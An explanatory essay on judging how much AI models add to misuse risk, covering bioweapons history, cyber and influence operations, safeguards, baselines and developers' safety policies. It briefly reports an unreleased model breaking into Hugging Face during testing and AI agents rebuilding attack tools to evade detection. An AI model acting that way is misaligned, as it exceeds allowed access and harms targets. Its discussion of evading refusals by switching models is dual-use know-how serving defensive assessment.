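| Detection, law and deterrence | Removes clues such as clumsy grammar | Changes its methods quickly once defenders notice them | Immunity from punishment |
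| Society's capacity to absorb the harm | Points out badly prepared targets | Hits many targets at once, which strains whoever responds | Any way to undo existing backups, vaccines and insurance |
| The model's own safeguards | A less guarded model may answer instead | May ignore safeguards built into other software | Access that the developer has withdrawn |

Early misuse studies mostly tested chatbots, so they are a poor guide to the third column. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, explains how agents differ from chatbots in biology. Many specialised biology programs need a user who can choose the right one, prepare its inputs, write scripts and interpret the output. An agent can do some of that work, which lowers the barrier without advancing the science. The Forum also forecasts that agents may soon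 run whole projects across several tools and remote laboratories.

AI use has gone further in cyber attacks, because nearly every step happens on a computer. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a political hacker, several criminals and a state spy who each ran sustained campaigns against several victims. Anthropic judged that such campaigns would have required many skilled operators a year earlier. In most of the operations, AI carried out or coordinated the attack, while people chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data. Anthropic picked these cases because they were notable, so they show what some attackers can now do but may not be typical.

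Trust is harder for a model to replace. In the terrorism journal CTC Sentinel (2026), Peter Bergen reports on interviews by Antonia Juelich of Cambridge University with 27 former members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram. They had used AI to plan attacks and design explosives, and members of Islamic State had come to train them in its use in person. Someone acting alone would have had access to the same chatbots but not to this training.

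The assessor can start with past failures to find out which barriers matter for a given actor. A group that the police caught buying equipment met a different barrier from one that bought it and couldn't make it work. People who do the same work legally can also explain what takes up their time. The assessor then writes down, for each barrier, what result would show that a model had removed it. A written test may be enough if the barrier is information, but testing for tacit knowledge requires somebody to do the physical work. If the barrier is a controlled material, testing the model will show little, and the assessor should talk to suppliers instead.

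### Chances multiply and costs add

Suppose that an attack has three steps, all of which must succeed, with illustrative chances of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1. The chance of completing it is

0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.01.

If a model raises the first chance to 0.8, the total quadruples to 0.04. In general, raising a step's chance from p to p′ multiplies the total by p′/p. Since no chance can exceed 1, help with one step can multiply the total by at most 1/p. For a step that already succeeds nine times in ten, the limit is 1/0.9, a gain of about 11%. For the third step in the example, the limit is a factor of 10. The hardest step therefore leaves the most room for improvement, though the model may be unable to help with it.

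Small gains also compound. A model that makes each of ten steps 20% more likely to succeed multiplies the chance of completing all ten by 1.2¹⁰, or about six. An assessor who looked at each step separately might dismiss every gain as trivial.

When the barrier is cost, a model can save no more than the cost of the tasks it takes over. For example, a propaganda campaign might cost $100,000, with $10,000 spent on research, $15,000 on writing and $75,000 on accounts, advertising and staff to run them. A model that makes writing ten times cheaper saves 13.5% of the total, and one that writes everything for free saves 15%. The $75,000 is then 88% of the remaining cost, and further progress in writing can't reduce it. Google DeepMind has based a method for finding bottlenecks in cyber attacks on costs of this kind.

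Multiplication suits steps where failure ends the attempt, and addition suits steps that anyone can complete by spending enough. Most real operations contain both.

### Linked steps, other routes and second tries

Multiplying the chances of success at each step gives the right overall chance only if each figure applies to actors who completed the earlier steps. Suppose one actor in ten can manage the first step and one in ten can manage the second. If the two abilities are unrelated, one in 100 can manage both. But if both steps depend on the same general competence, the same one in ten can manage both.

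The link also changes how much a model can raise the success rate. Suppose a model makes the first step trivial for everybody. If the two steps require unrelated abilities, the success rate rises from 1% to 10%. If both require the same competence, the rate stays at 10%, because the people who needed the model to pass the first step still fail at the second. A model that supplied the competence itself would help with both steps.

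Actors may also have a choice of routes. If one route works 1% of the time and another 3%, a model that doubles the first to 2% changes nothing for an actor who would have taken the second. If the model raises the first route to 4%, the actor gains one percentage point, not three. Likewise, if a model cuts the cost of one route from $100,000 to $60,000 when another was available for $70,000, the actor saves $10,000. Studying a single route therefore tends to exaggerate both the model's effect and the benefit of blocking that route. Assessors make the opposite error, underestimating the model's effect, when it opens a route they never listed.

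Attackers can also try more than once. At a 1% chance of success per attempt, 50 independent attempts have a 39% chance of at least one success. At 4% per attempt, the chance is 87%, so a fourfold improvement in each attempt only slightly more than doubles the chance that the harm happens at all. The expected number of successes still rises fourfold, from 0.5 to 2. That number matters more for fraud, since every success has a victim. The chance of at least one success matters more for an attack so large that a single one would be a catastrophe.

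If an actor can keep retrying, a low chance of success may only make a step more expensive. If a step works one time in ten and each try costs $2,000, the actor spends $20,000 on average to get past it, and a model that doubles the success rate halves that cost. This assumes that failing is safe. If each failure carries a 30% risk of arrest, an actor who never gives up succeeds before arrest only 27% of the time, or 45% with the doubled success rate. These calculations also treat the tries as independent. If a group repeats the same mistake on every try, the extra tries don't help it, and something like this happened to Aum Shinrikyo.

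### Aum Shinrikyo and the skill that is hard to write down

Aum's failed biological weapons programme ran alongside its chemical one, under the same leaders. Much of what outsiders know about the biological programme comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* by Yuki, Hough and colleagues (2011), who interviewed and corresponded with former leaders of the cult. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of that research project, retells the story at length in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*.

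By 1995 the cult had about 10,000 members in Japan and some two dozen properties, and it was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, turned towards mass killing after the cult won almost no votes in the 1990 parliamentary election. The cult first chose botulinum toxin. Members avoided the collections that supply bacteria to legitimate laboratories, presumably because the police might have traced the purchase, and looked for their own source. They made an estimated 450 tonnes of liquid. It had no effect on mice, and one member nearly drowned in a tank of it without falling ill. They still sprayed it from trucks near two American naval bases, Narita airport and the parliament building. Nobody seems to have been affected, and the authorities didn't notice.

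Later in 1990, the police arrested three of the cult's leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. They knew nothing of the chemical weapons plant being built there, but the cult expected a raid and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities. It started again in 1992, this time with anthrax. It obtained a strain used in vaccines and mass-produced it without evidence that it was dangerous. When members sprayed the product from a rooftop, neighbours complained about the smell. The police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack.

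Several barriers from the list appear in this story. Fear of detection kept the cult from using its easiest source of material, and an unrelated arrest deprived it of its facilities. Bleek thinks that fixing the most likely cause of failure, the lack of a harmful strain, wouldn't have been enough. The cult would probably have struggled to grow the organism and then to spread it, and its own members would almost certainly have been exposed. Several terms in the multiplication were close to zero, so the product would have stayed close to zero even if a chatbot had corrected one of them. However, a constantly available chatbot might have prompted the cult to stop and check what it had made.

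At the study's launch, Richard Danzig, who led the research project, explained why the chemists did better. He said that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). The head of the biological programme had studied veterinary medicine and virology but had no practical feel for bacteria. The chemists' success was still limited. Most of the cult's attempts to assassinate people with other chemical agents failed, and even the subway attack killed relatively few people for such a crowded, enclosed space.

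One cult is thin evidence, and Bleek attributes its failure as much to its own bungling as to the difficulty of the task. Bergen's history in CTC Sentinel describes a second case, Islamic State, which had about 30,000 fighters and taxed a population larger than New York City's but produced only weak chemical weapons. Even with that money and those recruits, the group evidently didn't acquire the skill it lacked, at least not quickly.

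*Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, by the biodefence scholar Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, gives the fullest argument for why they don't. Her main example is a Soviet plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, which received detailed protocols and samples for an anthrax weapon that a Russian institute had already designed. Production still took five years. The staff couldn't fill the gaps in their knowledge until a team from the institute came to work with them, and adapting the process to the new site took three more years.

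She distinguishes several forms of tacit knowledge. Some belongs to one person, who may be unaware of having it, some belongs to a team and is lost when the team breaks up, and some lies in how an organisation arranges its work. A model's written advice conveys little of this knowledge, and a novice can't tell when the advice is wrong. She also objects that most assessments stop at the design of the organism, although a weapon also requires production, scaling up, testing and dissemination, each with its own skills. Secrecy also makes it harder for a covert group to learn.

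Her cases are better evidence that a recipe is not enough than they are a guide to what terrorists could do, because the Soviet plant was trying to make a military weapon in quantity and a terrorist might settle for much less. In 1984, followers of a religious commune in Oregon deliberately gave about 750 people food poisoning, none of whom died, without anything like a state programme behind them.

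Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that people overrate tacit knowledge as a barrier. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who taught himself difficult chemistry and built a bomb, and they report that three models from 2024 gave accurate guidance for recovering a live virus in the laboratory. They conclude that models can already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon. The bomb is a doubtful precedent, since Danzig's point was that chemistry is easier to learn from written instructions than bacteriology is. The virus test is better evidence, but it consisted of conversations with the models, so it shows that their guidance was accurate but not whether a beginner could follow it.

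Models have improved at the part of the skill that people can put into words. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures, and newer systems can watch or listen and give advice during the work. Some of the rest may become easier to write down. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026), which isn't about biology, reports that models can infer experts' unspoken rules from their decisions and explain them to novices. That requires a record of experts at work, which a covert group may not have.

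Models have lowered the barriers to physical laboratory work less. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with models often reached expert level, but only on work done at a computer. Novices in a laboratory trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

Automation might remove the need for practical laboratory skill altogether. Cloud laboratories run experiments for remote customers, and companies make DNA to order. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* expects cloud laboratories to spread some skills whose scarcity used to hold weapons programmes back, although people remain essential for oversight. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, accepts that machines will take over more of the skilled work, and says that even the most sceptical experts she interviewed expected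 general-purpose laboratory robots to manage it eventually. For now, experts have to make adjustments for each new procedure, and a customer who contracts out one stage still has to complete the others. Olvera assumes that no legitimate automated laboratory would do the most dangerous work, but admits that the rules to ensure this aren't yet in place.

The automated laboratories studied in *Creativity in the BioFoundry* (2026) needed expertise in automation, programming and biology, and one participant described staff who "babysat" the robots. Those staff are another barrier, because they might ask what an order is for.

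A reader of Olvera's essay who has worked with DNA objected that most laboratory handling takes only basic coordination and first-year chemistry, and that Aum's incompetence was extremely unusual. The objection may be right for some steps and wrong for others, which is a good reason not to score "tacit knowledge" as a single barrier in a threat profile. Diagnosing a failure, doing the physical work and keeping a team learning in secret are separate skills. Current models can help a good deal with the first and much less with the second, and nobody has shown that they help more than a little with the third.

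### Influence operations and the problem of being heard

An influence operation is a covert campaign, often by a government, to steer public debate. Unlike Aum's weapons, the material is easy for anyone to produce, and the hard part is getting people to notice and believe it. Language models write fluent posts in any major language, so if writing had been the main obstacle, these campaigns should have become much more successful.

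The clearest evidence comes from a case in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026). A user linked to Rybar, a Russian propaganda network, generated seven posts with one prompt, and six of them appeared on X from six different accounts. The most popular got more than 150,000 views from an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least popular got 57 views from an account with 827 followers. OpenAI concluded that the size of each account's following probably mattered more than the text. Six posts are too few to prove this, and views differed about 2,600-fold while followers differed about 725-fold, so something else also affected the views. But the same model wrote all six posts from the same prompt, so it is hard to attribute the difference to the model.

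Investigators often rate these campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 (activity that stays on one platform and shows no sign of spreading) to 6. Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024) reported that the first five AI-assisted operations OpenAI exposed, in May 2024, all scored 2 or less. Two years and several generations of models later, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) gave two Chinese campaigns the lowest score. In a work report they fed to ChatGPT, one set of operators said their priorities were believable accounts that would last, advertising, and backup accounts in case the platform closed the first ones.

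Influence operations that rely on volume alone do badly. Alethea's *One Network, Three Ballots* (2026) traced a Russian operation that used more than 1,000 fake accounts in October 2026 to produce about 150,000 reposts in three days. Within days, X suspended most of those accounts, leaving about 38,000 reposts visible. The original posts drew little authentic engagement.

Campaigns do better when they publish through outlets that already have an audience. A Russian operation in OpenAI's February report had one Facebook page with about 3,000 followers and others with almost none, but it scored a low 4 on the scale because it placed articles on African news sites under the name of a Norwegian-trained scholar who doesn't seem to exist. In October, the company's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two more campaigns that used invented journalists and a think tank as cover.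 Apparent reach can also be fake. OpenAI had scored an earlier campaign at 3, partly because it seemed to have partnerships with British websites, but lowered the score when other researchers showed that the partnerships were probably fictional.

Most of this evidence comes from a company describing misuse of its own product, and it covers only the operations the company caught. Views and reposts also don't measure whether people changed their minds. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) finds that AI can increase both the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but leaves open whether they shift opinion.

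Persuasion may be the wrong test, however. In *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026), two researchers from Clemson University discuss a Russian campaign that spread invented stories about Ukraine's president. These operations now mostly aim to change what people talk about, so the researchers followed the stories into social media and Google searches. If the threat profile defines the harm as changing what people talk about, the stories have to get attention but people don't have to believe them. This removes the barrier of persuading people and leaves the others in place.

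AI systems can also distribute a campaign's false claims. In late October 2026, Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated falsehoods from a fake video accusing James Talarico, a US Senate candidate in Texas, of misconduct, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. A person who distrusts an unknown account on X may well trust the answer box at the top of a search. An assessor who tested only how persuasively a model writes would miss this route, and the model that spreads the material needn't be the one that wrote it.

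### Safeguards as one barrier among several

A developer's safeguards can make a harm impossible for a few actors, and for many more they add delay, cost and a risk of exposure. A case in OpenAI's February report illustrates this fairly well. In October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, and the model refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without the model's help. The wider effort had hundreds of staff and ran Chinese open-weight models on its own machines, so one refusal was at most a nuisance. But the user's second request gave investigators a description of the campaign, which they used to find its posts and publish an account of it.

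Refusals are therefore only part of what a safeguard does. NTI's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*, from a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, emphasises catching attempted misuse, stopping it and passing on what the developer learned. Even weak monitoring can matter. Suppose each day's work with a model carries a 2% chance that someone notices and acts. A 30-day project then has about a 45% chance of exposure, assuming that the actor keeps using the monitored model and that the authorities follow up.

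The value of a refusal depends on the actor's next-best option. If an actor's chance of success were 1% with a search engine, 3% with an open-weight model and 4% with a new, guarded model, consistent refusals by the guarded model would lower that chance by only one percentage point, because the actor could use the open-weight model instead. Without the open-weight model, they would lower it by three. CTC Sentinel cites tests in which the non-profit Tech Against Terrorism questioned 27 models about weapons of mass destruction and judged that a third gave real assistance. If that judgement is sound, an actor refused by one model has several others to try.

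Something similar may have happened in Anthropic's cases. The company found no malicious cyber activity on its most capable models, which have extra safeguards, but found a lot on its other models. The safeguards may have worked, but attackers may also have found the other models good enough.

Several safeguards together can be much stronger than one, but the same caution about linked steps applies. Two filters that each miss 10% of harmful requests let through 1% if their misses are unrelated, and 10% if they miss the same ones. NIST warns that few techniques exist for checking whether safeguards are adequate under real-world conditions, so the assessor will often have to guess how much the misses overlap. This is harder with agents because, as the Frontier Model Forum notes, the warning signs may be spread across many small actions, where a filter that checks one question and one answer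 at a time won't detect them.

### Barriers change while the assessor is measuring them

Defenders get new models too. A bank can use one to spot unusual payments, and a software company can use one to find flaws in its own products before a criminal does. Whether this helps in time depends on how quickly the defence reaches the people who need it.

Suppose, to take illustrative numbers, that a type of fraud succeeds 1,000 times a year and a new model raises that to 3,000. Banks have a remedy that would bring the figure down to 1,200, but installing it takes 18 months. The model then leads to 3,000 extra frauds during the wait and 200 extra a year afterwards. An assessor who looked only at the long run would call the model's effect small, although the wait produces as many extra frauds as the 15 years after it. If the banks had started six months before the model came out, there would have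 been 2,000 extra frauds during the wait instead of 3,000, which is one argument for giving defenders early access.

Some defences weaken as attackers get faster. Security companies have long slowed spies down by learning to recognise their tools, which forced the spies to build new ones. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group that had AI agents rebuild any tool a security product recognised. Recognising tools still works, but it now sets the attacker back less each time, and Anthropic believes a capable attacker could in theory adapt faster than defenders can respond. Defences that don't depend on recognising tools, such as phoning a supplier to confirm its new bank details, should hold up better.

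Society's capacity to absorb harm changes slowly, and it reduces the size of the harm more than its probability. A hospital with tested backups may still suffer a ransomware attack, but it can return to normal care within days. Better disease surveillance and vaccine production limit an outbreak whether a terrorist, an accident or nature started it. These systems take years to build, so an assessor shouldn't count planned capacity as if it already existed.

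Companies that make DNA can screen orders and check who their customers are, but this barrier is uneven. The Frontier Model Forum reports that upgraded screening software catches some dangerous sequences that AI has rewritten, and that the software will need continual revision as design methods improve. An open letter cited by the Forum was still calling for mandatory screening in June 2026. Where screening is voluntary, the assessor should rate this barrier by the least careful supplier that the actor could realistically use.

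## Choosing what to compare the model with

Actors can choose where to get help as well as materials, so a claim that a model gives uplift always means that it helps more than some other source would. The claim is incomplete until the assessor names that source. The same model can correctly be judged dangerous when compared with a library book and harmless when compared with a chatbot released a month earlier.

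The email fraud group's difficulties start when an employee writes back, so suppose a tester counts how many of 100 such exchanges end with the employee agreeing to pay. With the new model, 12 do. The table compares that result with six alternatives, using illustrative figures.

| What the group would use otherwise | Successes per 100 exchanges | Change with the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Web search and old templates | 3 | +9 |
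| A textbook on business English | 4 | +8 |
| Translation software | 6 | +6 |
| Last year's best chatbot | 10 | +2 |
| Today's best open-weight model | 11 | +1 |
| A hired writer with fluent English | 14 | −2 |

Someone could alarm people by reporting that the model quadruples the group's success rate, or reassure them by reporting the same change as a rise of one percentage point.

Web search is a common choice because nearly everyone has it. But search engines now put AI-written answers at the top of the page, so a tester who gives the comparison group internet access may be comparing one model with another. A textbook is slow to use but reliable, and makes a fair comparison in subjects that change little. In computer security, specialist software was the natural comparison for years, because attackers had automated tools long before they had chatbots.

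The hired writer does better than the model in the table, but the group might still switch to the model because a writer wants wages, can handle only a few exchanges at a time and might go to the police. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses an expert as the comparison in its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. The threshold is whether a well-funded team could use the model for work that would otherwise require recruiting one of a small number of leading specialists, perhaps a few hundred people worldwide. A model that only equals such a specialist could still matter a great deal, since most groups can't recruit one.

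The baseline should be the best option that the actor would realistically use, given price, skill and the fear of being traced. Last year's chatbot and today's open-weight model are demanding baselines, and often the right ones for a release decision, if the actor would really use them. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, note that running and retraining the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise. A group that spends $3,000 a month may have to use a smaller model, or rent access from a company that could cut it off.

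The right comparison also depends on the decision being made. A developer choosing between publishing a model's parameters and offering it through a monitored service should compare those two forms of release. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that the monitored service is safe, because its safeguards can fail too. A government that wants to know whether AI as a whole has made fraud worse needs to compare the fraud that occurs now with what would occur without AI.

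### What earlier studies left out

Kapoor and colleagues' check of earlier research covered seven kinds of misuse, with one study for each. These were spear phishing (fraudulent emails tailored to the recipient), cyber attacks, disinformation, biological weapons, voice-cloning scams, non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material. Counting up their notes on each study against the six steps gives this result:

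| Step | Done | Partly done | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the threat | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Describe the existing risk | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Describe the existing defences | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Show evidence of marginal risk | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Consider how easily defenders could adapt | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| State uncertainties and assumptions | 3 | 0 | 4 |

Nearly all the studies identified who might misuse a model and how, but most didn't compare this with what people could already do without one. The phishing study barely considered the filters built into email services and operating systems. The disinformation study showed that models made writing cheaper but left out the cost of running accounts and avoiding moderators, which Kapoor and colleagues thought was probably larger. The biology study didn't compare the model with information already on the internet or mention controls on raw materials.

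The one complete study, by Thiel and colleagues in 2023, dealt with child sexual abuse material and required no experiment on volunteers. As a baseline, it found that photorealistic computer-generated images made up less than 1% of the material on the forums they examined. Most of the generated images came from the openly available Stable Diffusion models. The study also described existing defences, such as platforms' databases of known images, and explained how large numbers of new images would strain them. Moderators and police would have to search through lifelike fakes for real children who needed help.

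The scores are a little harsh on the other six studies. Kapoor and colleagues included studies that were not meant to compare open models with anything, and they picked only one per subject. The table is better evidence of what readers could conclude from this literature than of how competent the researchers were.

### Two verdicts from early 2024

Kapoor and colleagues judged that automated vulnerability detection poses low marginal risk and altered intimate images pose considerable risk. They based these judgements on comparisons with older tools and closed models.

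Open models showed no clear advantage over existing tools or closed models at finding software flaws. Attackers already had fuzzers, which feed unusual inputs into software until something breaks, and free kits for testing whether a system can be broken into. When Kapoor and colleagues showed ChatGPT and the open-weight model Llama 2 the same faulty code, both spotted the problem. Keeping such a model closed might not have prevented much misuse, because the developer would struggle to tell an attacker's request from that of a programmer fixing a bug. The group knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully used open models for this purpose.

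For making intimate images, open models were easier for a novice to use than Photoshop and easier to strip of guardrails than closed models. People had already been harmed by then, so the evidence didn't rest on a demonstration. Kapoor and colleagues thought it would help if platforms took down the adapted models and the images, but expected some of the trade to move to small or encrypted services.

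The cyber verdict dates from February 2024 and needs redoing. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the Astra model had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber security. With suitable tools and access, Astra can find unknown security holes in many well-defended targets and work out how to exploit them without human direction, which the fuzzers and kits of 2024 could not do. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that an unreleased OpenAI model also broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing.

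These events undermine one main assumption behind the old verdict, that better models would not dramatically shift the balance between attack and defence. They don't show that open models now add considerable risk, because Astra is a closed model. The other main assumption was that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. That may still hold while the strongest models stay behind safeguards, but Tse and colleagues describe open-weight models as increasingly close to the frontier. A new analysis should start by testing what the best open-weight models can do against well-protected systems.

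### How small increases add up

Assessing marginal risk directs effort to what a model changes. If a capability is already cheap and easy to find, a developer who withholds it inconveniences honest users and stops hardly anyone from misusing it. Money would do more good spent on restricting capabilities that malicious actors can't get elsewhere, or on protecting the targets of attacks. Assessing marginal risk also makes it harder to blame a new model for dangers that existed before it.

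The trouble starts when each release becomes the baseline for the next. Suppose an attempt at some harm succeeds 1% of the time without AI, and ten successive models each raise the chance by a tenth. (These figures are illustrative.) The chance is then

1% × 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6%.

A developer whose rule allowed increases of up to 15% would have approved all ten models. The tenth adds only about 0.24 percentage points to the risk, but the whole series adds about 1.6. Tse and colleagues warn that the risk from open-weight releases can add up in the same way, though each release may look acceptable by itself. The arithmetic assumes that defences stay the same. If banks and software companies improve their defences as fast as the models improve, the risk may not rise at all, so an assessor who tracks the models over several years has to track the defences too.

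Comparing a model with its rivals causes a different problem. Suppose three developers offer equally capable models, and access to any one of them raises the chance of success from 1% to 4%. If one developer withdraws its model, actors use another and the chance stays at 4%. Each developer can truthfully say that its own marginal risk is zero, although the three models together have added three percentage points. The first developer to release a model couldn't have said this, so every developer has a reason to let another release first. Assessing one model at a time can also miss the combined effects of several models.

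Anthropic accepts that the overall risk depends on several developers, and concludes that no single company can fix it. In its earlier policy, it committed to bringing the absolute risk from its own models down to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. Absolute risk means the risk that remains with the developer's safeguards in place, without subtracting what people could do with other models. Anthropic dropped that commitment in the third version of the policy, which took effect in February 2026. It argues that if one developer paused to add protections while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace of development and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

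That is a serious argument against pausing alone. It is much weaker as a reason for dropping a safeguard that takes little money or effort, since keeping one would hardly affect a company's place at the frontier. The argument also depends on the company's judgement that the world is better off with it in the race, and a rival could make the same judgement about itself just as sincerely.

### Baselines that stay put

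One remedy is to compare every model with a world that has no AI. With the same starting point each time, assessors can see how many small increases in the help that models give add up. But the comparison gets less realistic every year. Testers have to find volunteers who will work without AI, and keep them away from the AI answers in ordinary search results. Assessors also learn little about the effect of a particular release. Once models in general give substantial help, every capable new model will fail the test, including one whose withdrawal would not reduce the risk.

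One compromise is to compare a model with the tools available at a fixed date. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the company's legal duties in California and the European Union, a model reaches the second risk tier for chemical and biological threats if it gives novices meaningful help compared with "unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021", the year before ChatGPT. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons suggests a later baseline, a world whose best AI models are those of 2023.

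A fixed date stops the baseline from drifting, but the choice of date affects what gets counted. An assessor using Anthropic's date would not count any help that 2023 models already gave. An old baseline is also hard to recreate. Kapoor and colleagues complain that developers regularly retire closed models, which stops other researchers from repeating a study. Open-weight models from the same year are easier to keep. Defences have also changed since 2021, so an assessor using a 2021 baseline has to imagine how someone with that year's tools would fare against current defences.

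OpenAI's tiers show how easy it is to mix up fixed and moving baselines. The description of the lowest tier includes a model that offers minimal advantage over public information or search engines, but it doesn't give a date for that comparison. As search engines improve, a model could add almost nothing to them and still be far more helpful than the tools of 2021, so it would fit the descriptions of both tiers.

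Another remedy is to report absolute and marginal risk side by side. Anthropic now promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant absolute risk, even if they add little to the risk from other developers' models. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi attributes a small marginal figure to other developers being worse. If Anthropic judges the industry-wide risk to be high and relies partly on a marginal argument to go ahead, it must also explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally approve the report, but when the marginal argument plays a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must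 approve it.

Reporting both figures is the best of these remedies because it shows readers the total and the latest addition to it. It is also more work, and the absolute figure is usually harder to estimate. It also doesn't settle which figure should decide the matter when the two lead to different conclusions. A cap on the cumulative increase would settle that, but unfairly. In the example of ten models, a cap of 50% above the original risk would block the fifth, because 1.1⁵ is about 1.61. The fifth developer alone would be penalised for an increase that four others had helped to cause. Tse and colleagues recommend a looser approach, in which developers periodically review whether the cumulative trend has changed the level at which they should hold back a release.

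### Rules about what rivals have released

Some developers have written a comparison with rivals into their own rules. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company doesn't deploy a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. But when OpenAI announced the 2025 version, it said it "may adjust" its requirements if another leading developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards".

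OpenAI attached four conditions to this adjustment. It would first rigorously confirm that the risk landscape had changed. It would also publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that the passage drew criticism. According to Constantin, OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, so an assessor should check the latest text before relying on this wording.

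One argument for such a rule is that safeguards have drawbacks. They block some legitimate questions from biologists and security researchers, who may then move to the less guarded rival. The people the safeguards were meant to stop can move too, and the careful developer then loses the chance to notice them. If nearly everyone who would misuse the model has an equally good alternative, strict safeguards prevent little misuse and still have these drawbacks. The requirement to announce a change also gives outsiders a chance to object.

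The argument depends heavily on "nearly everyone", but some people will misuse the chatbot they already have without looking for another, and the rival's model may be less capable or harder to get. OpenAI would also be deciding for itself, under commercial pressure, whether it had met the conditions. The third condition is a test of marginal risk, and once a careless rival has released its model, almost any relaxation will seem to add little risk by comparison. The fourth condition doesn't prevent companies from weakening their safeguards in turn. Suppose one company blocks 95% of harmful requests and its rival blocks 60%. The first company could drop to 70% and still be the more protective of the two. If the rival had a similar rule about a third company, it might drop below 60%, and the first company could then lower its own rate again.

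The *Frontier Governance Framework* is stricter. Its test for accepting a risk is based on the scale and probability of the harm and whether the safeguards are sufficient, and does not mention rivals' releases. An adjustment under the *Preparedness Framework* presumably wouldn't relax that test.

Anthropic handles the comparison in nearly the opposite way. Some of its commitments get stricter when competitors behave well, although it says of its recommendations for the whole industry that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The stricter commitments cover its most advanced models, which can automate AI research or greatly speed it up. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, it will match or exceed their precautions, and will delay development and deployment until it does. It makes a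 similar promise to delay if it has a clear lead. A careless competitor can therefore release Anthropic from the promise to delay, but doesn't trigger a reduction in safeguards. The weakness is that companies rarely know enough about each other's precautions to have such strong evidence.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, contains a narrower comparison. A developer that signs the code can skip independent outside evaluation of a risk if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable reference model. The developer has to know the reference model well enough to judge this, so it will often choose one of its own. The exemption spares developers from repeating expensive tests on a minor update, and doesn't by itself make a larger risk acceptable. But it relies on the earlier assessment being right, so if outside evaluators missed a danger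 in the reference model, the next model may not be independently checked for it.

### When anyone can download the baseline

A developer can withdraw a closed model or strengthen its safeguards, which returns the baseline to where it was. An open-weight release changes the baseline permanently, because nobody can recall the copies. Suppose, again with illustrative figures, that a closed model leads to two extra successful attacks a year until its developer fixes the problem after six months. The model has then caused one extra attack. An open-weight model with the same effect would cause 20 over a decade, unless defences improved or actors would have got an equally useful model from somewhere else in the meantime. The open-weight release also reduces the measured marginal risk of every later model, including closed ones.

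For this reason, Tse and colleagues, at the Chinese AI safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI, recommend lower capability thresholds for open-weight models than for closed ones. They also want developers to assess the most dangerous version that a well-resourced team could make from the published parameters. If a professional team removes the safeguards and publishes the result, a novice can use it without knowing how to remove them. The baseline for later models then includes that altered version, which may be considerably more useful to a criminal than the original.

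One proposal is to match the precautions for a release to how the new model compares with the best closed models. A model more capable than those would get the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring. One at about the same level would get standardised tests. One well below it would get simplified tests and rely more on self-governance by the community and industry.

This is a sensible way to ration effort, but it can fail badly if the closed models are well guarded. Suppose the best closed model could do 90% of the tasks in some harmful project but refuses to help, the best existing open-weight model can do 50%, and a new open-weight model can do 70%. The new model is well behind the closed one, but an actor whom the closed model refuses can now get help with 70% of the tasks instead of 50%. The baseline for that actor is the best existing model that will cooperate,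 and a new open-weight model can exceed that baseline without coming near the frontier. The lower thresholds that Tse and colleagues recommend would catch some of these cases, if the simplified tests are good enough to show when a model has crossed one.

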